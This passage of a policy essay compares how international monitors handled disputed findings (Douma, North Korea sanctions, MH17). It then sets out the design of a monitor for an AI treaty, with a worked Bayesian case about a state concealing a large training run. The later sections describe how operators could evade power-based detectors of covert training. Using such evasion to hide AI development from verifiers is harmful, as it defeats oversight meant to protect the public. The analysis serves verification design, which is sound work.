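Two months later, a group of academics who doubted the attack published a leaked 15-page study by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector. He had examined two gas cylinders, one on a balcony beside a hole into the room below and the other on a bed under a hole in the roof. Henderson thought it more likely that someone had placed them by hand than that they had fallen from an aircraft, which implied that rebels had staged the scene.

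Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had written most of an unpublished first draft of the mission's findings, spoke out in October 2019 under the name "Alex". WikiLeaks then published ten documents, including internal emails. Whelan's main complaint was that the OPCW had left out the opinion of German military toxicologists, who had told the mission's inspectors in June 2018 that the deaths did not look like chlorine poisoning.

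The OPCW interviewed 29 witnesses in an inquiry into the leaks. In its February 2020 report, it accused Henderson and Whelan of deliberately breaching confidentiality, though it found too little evidence that Whelan had leaked Henderson's study. The director-general, Fernando Arias, told member states that the two "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". This account comes largely from al-bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them right* (2026), whose author has also written a book-length reply to the dissenters.

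Whelan appealed to the International Labour Organisation's tribunal, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. It found fault with the disciplinary procedure and awarded him €20,000, well below the €350,000 he had first sought. His supporters called this a vindication, but the tribunal did not rule on what happened in Douma.

### The 2023 attribution report

By then a second OPCW team had investigated who was responsible. OPCW (2023) concluded on reasonable grounds that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. One ruptured on a roof and filled the building with chlorine, killing 43 people whom the team could name. The other leaked slowly and had mild effects on the first people to arrive. The team reviewed over 19,000 files and 66 witness statements, test-dropped cylinders and ran computer models of their fall. Syria did not let the team visit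 the sites.

Syria and Russia maintained that the attack was staged. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* lists theories the team tested, including that rebels had planted the cylinders and bodies, or that the gas had come from a nearby rebel warehouse. The team could not substantiate any of them. Syria replied that the report "lacks scientific proof", according to TRENDS MENA.

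The two governments also called the team illegal. The OPCW's members had created it in June 2018 by 82 votes to 24, after Russia used its veto to end an earlier joint OPCW-UN investigation. Russia argued that assigning blame was the Security Council's job, which would have given Russia a veto over any finding against its ally. Samples and witness testimony could not settle this objection, because it was about who may decide the facts.

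### How strong was the dissent?

The toxicologists' opinion is the dissenters' best evidence. Maté (2026) reports in *'Highly Protected'* that the Germans noted that the victims had apparently collapsed in piles in the middle of two rooms, without escaping, and had quickly foamed at the mouth and nose. Chlorine usually irritates people enough to make them run. Maté, a journalist who has campaigned for the dissenters, found that the OPCW had conceded to the tribunal that this expert information "was not included in the Final Report". The mission could have disagreed with the toxicologists, but it should have told readers it had consulted them.

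The 2023 team consulted another toxicologist, who judged that the symptoms were broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Such concentrations may explain why people had no time to escape. Maté objects that this expert assessed only selected witnesses' accounts and did not address the foam visible in videos. If he is right, the OPCW has two expert opinions based on different material, and it would be sensible to give both experts all of it and ask them again. But doubts about chlorine don't show that anyone staged the attack. Inspectors found no nerve agent, and Maté himself calls the 40 or more deaths unexplained. Staging the scene would have required dozens of bodies of people who had died in some other way.

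According to press reports, Whelan's draft also relied on clean biological samples from alleged victims. This argument was weak because nobody had expected those samples to show chlorine, as al-bab (2019) pointed out. His argument about the buildings was better. In Whelan (2026), he recalls telling Arias that the levels of some chlorinated compounds there were no higher than in nature. The 2023 team did at least reopen the question by having laboratories search their data again for specific chemicals.

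The OPCW's first answer to Henderson was poor. It said his study concerned who was responsible, which the first mission could not investigate, and told him to pass it to the new team. But whether a cylinder fell or somebody carried it upstairs also helps establish whether anyone used it as a weapon, and the mission's own report had relied on outside experts to assess the impact damage. The 2023 drop trials and modelling were a much better answer, but came almost four years after the leak.

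Whelan says he wrote to Arias twice, in March and April 2019, and got a reply in June that reminded him of his secrecy agreement but did not discuss the science. When he emailed two former colleagues that August, an official told them that Arias's instructions were "to not engage with this person". Whelan is not a neutral witness, but he says the OPCW submitted this email to the tribunal. The OPCW had good reasons for secrecy, because witnesses in Syria could have died if their names had leaked, but that risk does not explain why it could not publish a toxicologist's opinion anonymously.

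### Evidence since Assad's fall

Two weeks after Assad's government fell in December 2024, two doctors and a nurse who had treated patients in Douma said it had forced them to give false testimony to international investigators. One, the surgeon Mohammed al-Hanash, said officials had told him they knew where his family was, according to an AFP report in Al-Monitor (2024). Although the three could now be trying to please Syria's new rulers, their earlier testimony is worthless as evidence that the attack was staged, and a government with nothing to hide would have had less reason to threaten medics.

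Syria's new government has given the OPCW more than 50,000 pages of documents and opened many sites. Inspectors have since found undeclared chemical weapons (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). The best-described finds concern attacks other than the one in Douma. SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, links one recovered substance to the attacks on Ghouta in 2013 and Latamneh in 2017. These finds make it more plausible that the Syrian air force used chlorine in Douma, but they do not show that it did. Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, urges Syrian prosecutors to bring chemical weapons charges only if they can identify a specific incident and evidence. A monitor should apply the same standard to a laboratory that has broken other promises.

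The finding on Douma is probably correct, because anyone who claims the attack was staged now has to explain the medics' retraction as well as the drop trials and the deaths. The finding had little effect on the penalty. After an earlier report on the attacks in Latamneh, OPCW members gave Syria 90 days to comply. They suspended its vote and its right to hold office in April 2021, almost two years before the attribution report on Douma. Assad's government could easily bear that penalty, as Iklé might have predicted. Members restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026, after the government had changed (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*).

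### What publishing the disagreement could have changed

The OPCW could have published the toxicologists' opinion and Henderson's study in March 2019, with its reasons for rejecting them. Syria would still have denied the attack and Russia would have quoted both documents, but al-bab notes that a Russian letter of April 2019 made points strikingly similar to Henderson's even before his study leaked.

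Undecided governments would have benefited more, because they could have judged the disagreement on its merits. The leaks would also have revealed much less. Instead, these governments first had to ask why the OPCW had hidden the disagreement, which made a reasonable finding look like a cover-up. Having to publish its reasons might also have led the OPCW to consult a second toxicologist in 2019.

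Publishing dissent also makes agreement more informative. Suppose 80% of a monitor's findings are correct. A team member objects to 60% of its false findings but only 10% of its true ones. If the monitor hides the objections, every finding looks 80% likely to be true. If it prints them, a finding without one is:

> (0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 90% likely to be true

A finding that has drawn an objection is only 40% likely to be true before anyone has examined the objection. The monitor should therefore investigate the objection before publishing, and drop the finding if it has no good answer to the objection.

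### The North Korea panel

The UN's panel on North Korea included experts from rival states. Its eight experts came from the five permanent members of the Security Council, Japan, South Korea and one other country. When a Chinese or Russian expert signed a finding about Chinese or Russian companies, other governments had good reason to believe it.

The panel reached that agreement by omitting material. In *UN Panel of Experts*, former members told NK News that disputes between powerful states led to the panel dropping evidence, resistance to investigating some alleged breaches, and pressure to shorten reports. Governments also interfered after the experts had finished writing. In 2011 China blocked publication of a report, and in 2018 the United States accused Russia of making the panel remove references to Russian violations. Writing in PassBlue about sanctions panels generally, Carisch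 blamed almost all lapses in their standards of evidence on pressure from the Security Council's permanent members, including the Western ones.

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate. Thirteen Council members voted for renewal and China abstained. Russia had wanted an end date for the sanctions themselves, but it also had a more immediate interest in ending the panel, which was investigating reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons. In late April, just before their mandate ran out, the experts told the sanctions committee that debris from a missile that landed in Kharkiv, Ukraine, was North Korean.

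Russia's 2018 veto over Yemen only removed criticism of Iran from a resolution, and the Yemen panel survived. The North Korea panel needed a new mandate every year, so a single veto could close it. According to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the sanctions and the committee remained in place without the panel.

### Eleven governments replace it

In October 2024 eleven countries founded the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to do the panel's work outside the UN. They include the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, and all are American allies or close partners. The team had published three reports by September 2026:

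| Date | Subject | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Arms for Russia | at least 100 ballistic missiles, 9 million shells and rockets, and over 11,000 troops |
| October 2025 | Hacking and IT workers | at least $1.65 billion stolen from January to September 2025 |
| September 2026 | Workers abroad | 35,600 to 101,280 labourers in at least 17 countries |

The first two rows follow Euromaidan Press' *North Korea's troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine* and Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*.

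The team has published less often than the panel did. Its first report appeared thirteen months after the panel closed, and it had published only three by September 2026. At its usual two a year, the panel would have produced four or five in that time. But the team gained the freedom to choose its subjects. It devoted its whole first report to North Korea's arms trade with Russia without having to persuade a Russian expert.

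But it lost some independence. MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) relies on open sources and information from participating governments. The team writes that it cannot verify every media report it cites, but has "high confidence" in its assertions because the material fits what it already understood. That test could miss circular reporting if journalists got their stories from the same governments. Readers outside the alliance cannot check for this, and no Russian or Chinese expert has done so.

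The team gave countries a better right of reply than Rwanda got in 2012, but it was still flawed. The team gave 35 countries advance notice of the 2026 report, but printed their replies only if they contained substantive new information or described action the country had taken. A government's simple denial might therefore not appear in the report at all. The team should at least have listed the denials.

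North Korea calls the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) a US-backed "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*). This is weak evidence that the team has lost standing, because North Korea also rejected the UN's sanctions and the UN panel's work. Who acts on the team's reports is better evidence. In October 2026, the team's members and the EU cited the team's findings and welcomed new sanctions by the United States, Australia and the EU (The Korea Times, 2026, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*), but all of these governments already favoured pressure on North Korea.

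Most of the workers are in China and Russia, where the team has little influence. A Seoul rights group reported in June 2026 that North Korea's banned coal exports had rebounded, carried by a shipping network that runs through China and Russia (AsiaOne, *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses*, 2026). The panel's closure may have contributed to the rebound, but the exports may also have grown because the two countries no longer wanted to stop them.

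### The aviation council and flight MH17

In May 2025 the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's technical agency for air travel, ruled against Russia over the downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, for which Russia denied responsibility. A surface-to-air missile had destroyed the plane over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. In 2015 Russia blocked the Security Council from setting up a tribunal by vetoing the resolution. The Netherlands and Australia took the case to the ICAO council in March 2022.

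The civil aviation treaty lets its parties bring disputes to this council of 36 states, where nobody has a veto. States cannot vote on their own disputes, so Australia, a council member, had no vote in this case. Russia had lost its council seat in 2022. The council received written arguments and heard the parties over several sessions. Russia suspended its participation in summer 2024 (Gwara Media), but the council continued without it.

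On 12 May 2025 the council found the claims "well founded in fact and in law" (ICAO), ruling that Russia had broken the rule against using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Council vote on the Flight MH17 case* notes that this was the council's first decision on the merits of a dispute between states. The Dutch government spoke of a "large majority", according to The Kyiv Independent's *International Civil Aviation Organization rules Russia responsible for downing MH17*, but did not say how each state had voted. Without those votes, outsiders can't tell whether the case persuaded anyone beyond Ukraine's supporters.

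The case before the council was unusually strong. The rule was short and clear, and in November 2022 a Dutch court had convicted three men over the attack and found that Russia controlled the separatists in the area. A council of diplomats working alone would find it much harder to settle a dispute over a missile's trajectory or a training log. Its members may also vote as their governments instruct, whatever the evidence.

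The decision had a limited effect. It came almost eleven years after the attack, and the council left reparation for later. Russia continued to deny responsibility and appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025. Still, Russia had to answer a legal ruling from a UN body with members from every region, which is harder to dismiss than a report by eleven American partners.

### Five design choices

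These cases differ in who held power at each stage:

| | OPCW on Douma | UN panel on North Korea | MSMT | Aviation council on MH17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints investigators | the director-general | the UN, largely from rival powers | eleven governments | nobody, as the parties bring the evidence |
| Who can block publication | managers can omit material | members of the Security Council | the eleven governments | a majority of the council |
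| What happens to dissent | left out, then leaked | bargained over in private | not visible to outsiders | no breakdown of the votes |
| Who pays | member states | the UN budget | the eleven governments | member states |
| Who decides on a breach | member states by vote | Security Council, with vetoes | the eleven governments | council, without the parties |

A large contributor can influence an organisation in which no member has a veto. In 2002 the United States wanted to remove José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, and threatened to withhold its contribution of 22% of the budget. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7 (al-bab). A tribunal later awarded him compensation, but he did not get the job back. The next director-general would have known that he could lose the job by displeasing the United States. The dismissal also made it easy for Russia and the Douma dissenters, whom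 Bustani supports, to argue that the OPCW serves American interests.

### A monitor whose strongest members host the laboratories

The United States and China are home to most of the leading AI developers, and would probably be an AI monitor's most powerful members. Each could be the accuser in one case and the accused in another. If both had a veto, the monitor could report mainly on countries with less advanced AI. If neither belonged, both would see the monitor as a body like the MSMT.

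The best compromise would give both powers a role in the investigation but no power to stop it. Each could nominate experts, and an appointments board that neither controls would choose the team. A Chinese expert's signature under a finding against a Chinese laboratory would carry unusual weight. Experts should stay in office until somebody replaces them, because otherwise a member could refuse to fill posts. The United States did this at the World Trade Organization, and by December 2019 the organization's appeals body could no longer hear cases.

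Many of the people who understand frontier training have worked for a leading laboratory, so banning all of them from investigations would leave too few experts. The monitor could instead publish investigators' past employers and shareholdings, and keep them off cases about any company they have worked for in the last three years, or its direct competitors. Publishing this information would also make it harder to smear an investigator, as Rwanda did with Steve Hege, because their background would already be public.

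The monitor should publish its report automatically, for example 30 days after the accused has had a chance to reply. Members could attach objections but not delete anything. Disputes over redactions would go to an independent reviewer. The monitor's mandate should also continue until a large majority votes to end it, so that no single member could close it, as Russia did with the North Korea panel.

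The team should not need consensus, because that would give every member a reason to bargain over evidence. A majority could adopt a finding and print any dissenter's signed reasons beside it, along with the majority's answer. Experts may still dissent because their governments tell them to. If an American expert has dissented in every case against an American company, readers will learn to give the next dissent little weight, but they should still read the reasons. An instructed expert can occasionally be right, just as Whelan was right about the missing toxicology even though he attracted supporters whose arguments were very bad.

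Members could fund the monitor three years in advance, with no state providing more than 10% of the budget. A government angry about a finding could still leave, but the monitor would have the money to finish the case. The cap would make smaller members pay more than they do under the usual UN formula, and some would object. Taking money from AI companies would be worse, because the monitor would depend on the firms it investigates.

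The power to decide whether a breach occurred is the hardest to assign. The aviation council's rule would exclude the accused company's home state and any state that brought the complaint. In most disputes between the United States and China, that would leave the decision to the remaining members, such as Brazil, Norway and Kazakhstan. Neither the United States nor China would readily let them judge its most valuable companies. The two might prefer to keep a veto over penalties, as the permanent members of the Security Council do.

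That would be a reasonable concession if the monitor kept the power to establish facts and publish them. States can decide on penalties later, as they did with Syria, but nobody can recover the logs of a training run that the monitor was never allowed to investigate. The concession would still weaken deterrence, because a government that can veto its own penalty needs to fear only what others do outside the monitor. Those others would have to be willing to harm their own interests, for example by refusing to buy the offender's AI services or sell it chip-making equipment. The Netherlands could block equipment sales, since the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. But ASML would lose business, and the Netherlands might face retaliation from a much larger country.

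Some smaller consequences could follow automatically from a finding of breach, without a vote on penalties. The offender might lose its vote in the monitor, face more frequent inspections and have to file its training records monthly for two years. These measures would ruin neither power, so they are easier to agree on in advance. They would be too weak to deter a government that expected a decisive advantage from cheating, but could be enough to deter a company that just found filing a report inconvenient.

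## A worked example: a state denies an unreported training run

Suppose a treaty requires every state to report any training run above 10^26 operations, and the monitor suspects one state of hiding such a run. The percentages in this example are illustrative.

The suspected site has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. At 40% use for the 90 days from 1 March to 29 May, they would perform:

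> 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

That is three times the limit, which the site would have passed after 29 days. But this is only what the site could have done. The state says the site served customers all spring and trained nothing.

In a 2015 guideline, the European network of forensic institutes (ENFSI) tells forensic experts to weigh their findings against at least two competing propositions. Here, one proposition is that the site carried out an undeclared run above 10^26 operations, and the other is that it did not. The second is broader than the state's story, because it includes the possibility that the site trained three models with just under 10^26 operations each. In that case, the state would be lying about the training but would not have broken the treaty.

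### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

The monitor can weigh a whole file of evidence with the same odds calculation it would use for a single source. Before considering the evidence, it judges a hidden run at this site to be 5% likely, so its prior odds are 1 to 19. It then multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence, which is the probability of that evidence if the run took place divided by its probability if the run did not.

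If 80% of sites with a hidden run would show some sign, and 20% of other sites would show it too, the likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4. Odds of 1 to 19 become 4 to 19, a probability of 4 / (4 + 19), or 17%. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 favours the accused.

The ratio is easily mistaken for the odds of guilt, an error known as the prosecutor's fallacy. The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for experts in England and Wales, *Forensic science activities* (2026), warns against it. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives an example in which a bullet matches a gun with a ratio of 10,000, but the gun came from a list of 100,000 equally likely ones. The odds that this gun fired the bullet are only about 1 to 10.

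Sometimes an investigator can measure a ratio. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built software that recognises AI training from a chip's readings, such as power draw and temperature. On undisguised work, it flagged 98.9% of training and 3.06% of everything else, a ratio of about 32. If a disguise cut detection to 43%, as in their hardest cases, the ratio would be about 14. The monitor has no such tests for most of its evidence against the state, so it has to estimate those ratios.

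### Four pieces of evidence

The electricity supplier's hourly readings show that the site drew nearly constant power, day and night, for 90 days. That is unusual for a site that serves customers, but some sites that comply with the rules also run constantly at full capacity.

Sellers' records show that 100,000 chips went to the site, while the state's inventory lists 70,000. The state says that the other 30,000 broke or were moved. The gap is only weak evidence of a hidden run, because chip records are poor everywhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, which could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them.

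An engineer who left the site in June then tells the monitor that most of the chips were used for a single training run throughout the spring. Finally, a rival government reports that its intelligence service has learned of the same run, but will not say how.

| Evidence | Chance of it with a hidden run | Chance of it without one | Ratio | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 1 to 19 | 5% |
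| Constant power use | 80% | 20% | 4 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Inventory gap | 60% | 20% | 3 | 12 to 19 | 39% |
| Engineer's testimony | 30% | 5% | 6 | 72 to 19 | 79% |
| Rival's intelligence | 50% | 10% | 5 | 360 to 19 | 95% |

On ENFSI's scale, each of these ratios is "weak" support, but their product of 360 is "moderately strong".

At 17%, the estimate is still below the monitor's 20% threshold for an inquiry, so the monitor keeps the power readings on file and does a routine inventory check. At 39%, it opens a confidential inquiry and asks the state to explain the 30,000 missing chips and to preserve the site's job schedules, network records and customer logs. It can show the state the electricity readings and delivery records in full, because neither would expose an informant.

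When the monitor is 79% confident that a violation occurred, it presents its case to the state. It gives the site, the dates and the approximate amount of computing, but withholds any detail that only a few engineers could have known. At 95% confidence, it has passed both the 80% threshold for naming a violator and the 91% it might require for an accusation that could end the treaty.

The monitor must not count the same evidence twice. If the power readings first made it suspect this site, the 5% must be the rate of hidden runs among all sites of this kind, not the higher rate among sites with suspicious power readings. Multiplying by 4 already accounts for the readings.

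### When the intelligence came from the engineer

Multiplying ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the monitor assumes that the run did or did not take place. Suppose the monitor learns that the rival's intelligence service got its information from the same engineer. The service's report then adds nothing to her testimony, so its ratio drops from 5 to 1:

> 1/19 × 4 × 3 × 6 = 72/19, a probability of 79%

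The case is now just under the 80% threshold, although the documents in the file have not changed. If the monitor also has to discard the engineer's testimony, for example because she was on leave all spring and only heard rumours, the odds fall to 12 to 19, a probability of 39%. Without this one person's evidence, a case the monitor could have published barely justifies an inquiry.

The monitor should therefore ask the engineer whether she has spoken to any government, and ask the rival whether its source worked at the site. If the rival refuses to answer, the monitor should leave the ratio at 1.

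Two sources can also overlap only in part. The service might have intercepted a call between two of the engineer's colleagues, one of whom saw the run while the other had heard about it from her. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula for measurements whose errors follow a bell curve. If k sources have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth this many independent ones:

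> k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Two sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as 2 / 1.5, or 1.33, independent sources. The engineer and the service have ratios of 6 and 5, equivalent to two sources of about 5.5 each. Together they would be worth 5.5 to the power of 1.33, or roughly 10, instead of 30, and the probability of a hidden run would be about 86%. But nobody can measure the correlation between an engineer's memory and an intercepted call. *Honey authenticity*, an article on food testing, describes a simpler and more cautious rule: count only one of two findings that may be strongly correlated. This rule discards some real evidence, but it is much harder to abuse. If the investigator could also count the intelligence after the engineer's testimony, it would need a ratio of only 1.06 to lift the case over 80%, and an investigator who wanted to publish could easily convince himself that it had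 one.

Two physical signs can also share an innocent cause. Suppose the only innocent sites with missing chips are those with a secret military project, and these projects also keep power use constant. Both signs would then appear together at 20% of innocent sites. With a hidden run, they would appear together 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the time. The ratio for the pair would be 48/20, or 2.4, which is lower than the ratio for either sign alone. With the engineer's testimony, the probability of a hidden run would be 43% instead of 79%. The monitor should ask about such projects before it multiplies the signs' separate ratios of 4 and 3.

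### The state's best reply

The state's best answer is that the site was doing batch work, in which a finished model processes a large pile of material with nobody waiting for the answers. For example, a customer might have hired the site to translate a national archive. Such work can run day and night, and even a much better meter might not distinguish it from training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that detects the rhythm of a training run, which repeats about once a second. It caught at least 96% of simulated training runs, with false alarms 1% of the time, but they warn that batch work may produce a similar rhythm.

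If the state only asserts this, the monitor's estimate should barely change. A guilty state could say the same thing, and the monitor already allowed for batch work when it assumed that 20% of innocent sites would draw constant power.

Records are another matter. Suppose the state produces the contract, the invoices and millions of translated pages with dates from March to May. An innocent state whose site drew constant power might have a 60% chance of being able to produce such a file, while a guilty one might have a 10% chance of forging it convincingly. The file is therefore six times as probable if the state is innocent, so the monitor divides the odds by 6:

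> 72/19 ÷ 6 = 12/19, a probability of 39%

This probability is as low as it would have been if the engineer had never come forward. If the rival's intelligence had been independent of the engineer, the probability would still have dropped from 95% to 76%. In either case, the monitor would be wrong to publish before reading the reply.

### Evidence that would separate training from customer use

The monitor cannot meter a training run that ended in May, so it has to test the state's account against whatever records survive.

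The most useful request is probably for a random sample of the translation jobs, with the original inputs, the outputs and the model that produced them. Inspectors could rerun the jobs on hardware they trust and check whether the outputs match. They could also add up the computing the whole contract needed. If the translations would have taken 5,000 chips, the state still has to explain what the other chips were doing.

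ENFSI recommends writing down what each result would mean before doing the test, so that nobody can change the interpretation afterwards. Suppose a guilty state would fail the rerun 90% of the time, while a state that was innocent or had hidden only smaller, permitted runs would fail 10% of the time, for example because it had lost some files. A failure would multiply the odds of guilt by 9, raising the probability from 39% to 85%. A pass would divide the odds by 9, lowering the probability to 7%. The test is worth running because either result would change what the monitor does next.

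Network records could also help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips training one model on different batches of data must keep sharing their results, whereas chips answering separate requests do not. Heavy traffic across the whole site would therefore be hard to explain as translation, though newer training methods may need less traffic. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes devices that log random samples of the data entering and leaving the chips, so that inspectors can later check whether the cluster ran only what the operator declared. Such devices would have been very useful here, but only if someone had installed them before March.

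Inspectors might also ask the site to repeat its translation work while they record the power use, then compare this with recordings from the spring. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a similar comparison on a single chip. A detector that had learned only permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of training recordings, even when he disguised the training in five ways. But an operator who secretly trains a model during the inspectors' recording can make the comparison fail. When Kimpson mixed 18 short recordings of training into the 340 that set the alarm level, the detector missed all hidden training of one kind and raised no extra alarms. Nobody has shown that the method works for a whole site, and an electricity supplier's hourly readings would be far too coarse for it.

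Proving that training took place would not prove a breach, because the treaty covers only large runs. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that an operator who controls the workload could hide at least 41% of a chip's full computing capacity from a power meter. At this site that would be 3.2 × 10^26 operations, or the entire suspected run. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, including letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9%, or about 4.6 × 10^25 operations. That is below the limit, but the measurements came from an older type of chip. To tell one large run from three smaller ones, the monitor would need job schedules or saved copies of the model.

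### How to word each result

| State of the case | Probability | Wording | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent pieces of evidence | 95% | "very likely" | hears the reply, then names the state |
| The intelligence came from the engineer | 79% | "likely" | puts the case to the state only |
| The engineer's testimony also goes | 39% | "possible" | continues the confidential inquiry |
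| The engineer's testimony stands, but the state supplies records | 39% | "possible" | asks for a sample of jobs to rerun |
| The rerun fails | 85% | "very likely" | hears the reply to that result, then names the state |
| The rerun passes | 7% | "cannot exclude", kept on file | closes the inquiry and tells the state |

If the rerun fails and the state has no better answer, the published finding could read:

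> The site very likely (about 85%) carried out an undeclared training run above 10^26 operations between 1 March and 29 May. The evidence consists of electricity readings, delivery records, a confidential source, and a failed rerun of the customer work that the state says the site performed. The probability would be about 74% if the confidential source deserved half the weight we gave it. The state denies the run, and its full reply is in the annex.

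The engineer would have to agree to the words "a confidential source", since the state may well guess who it was.

If the rerun passes, the monitor should also tell every government that received the allegation that it passed. It should not announce that the site trained nothing, because the monitor tested only a sample of the jobs.

### Objections to the numbers

Most of the ratios in this example are judgements. If each of the three ratios used to calculate the 79% figure could be 1.5 times too high or too low, the correct figure could be anywhere from 53% to 93%. The difference between 79% and 80% is therefore not meaningful, although the monitor still needs a threshold.

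The Forensic Science Regulator limits this false precision in court. Experts can give a ratio to two significant figures only if they have good data. If they rely on experience alone, they should give their opinion in words and disclose that it rests on experience. When an opinion combines several methods, they should report it only as precisely as the least precise method allows. The engineer's ratio of 6 is mostly a guess about human behaviour, so an expert in an English court would probably have to describe the whole case in words. The monitor should still publish numbers so that outsiders can check its record, but it should round them and say which are guesses.

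Governments will also disagree about the 5% starting probability. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations of nuclear arms control, which might justify a low figure. But nobody can count the attempts that inspectors missed, and cheating with chips may be easier than cheating with missiles. The answer depends heavily on this choice:

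| Starting probability | All four pieces of evidence | Without the intelligence | Also without the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 42% | 11% |
| 5% | 95% | 79% | 39% |
| 20% | 99% | 95% | 75% |

Two states could agree on every piece of evidence and still vote differently because they began with different estimates of the probability of a violation. If the threshold is 80%, an ally of the accused that starts at 1% would find the full file insufficient, while a rival that starts at 20% would accept the case even without the intelligence.

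Forensic scientists usually deal with this by having the expert report the ratio and the judge or jury supply the prior odds, as *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* explains. The monitor could likewise publish its ratios and a table like the one above, so that each government can start from its own probability. The monitor still has to choose a starting probability to decide whether to name the state, and it should publish that probability before it investigates anyone.

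Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object even to giving someone else the ratio to use. They argue that a likelihood ratio is one person's judgement, and that the theory behind it does not allow another person to use it in their own calculation. Aitken, Nordgaard and colleagues (2018) criticised this argument in a commentary. Even if this criticism is right, Lund and Iyer's practical advice is useful. They want experts to show the range of ratios that different reasonable assumptions would produce. For the engineer, the monitor could report a range of 3 to 12 and state the assumptions behind each end.

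A single number can also hide a disagreement within the monitor's own team. Suppose one expert trusts people and another trusts instruments:

| | Power use | Inventory gap | Engineer | Probability | Without the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2 | 3 | 12 | 79% | 24% |
| Expert B | 8 | 3 | 3 | 79% | 56% |

Experts A and B both sign the same 79% estimate, so they appear to agree. But if the engineer's testimony is discredited, A will think the state is probably innocent, while B will still think it is probably guilty. Governments can foresee this disagreement only if the monitor publishes each expert's ratios as well as the total.

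How much doubt to accept is a political judgement that better numbers would not settle. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. These figures reflected how much uncertainty each government could accept, not a seismologist's calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. The 80% threshold is also a political judgement, so states should agree on it before they know whose data centre it will apply to.
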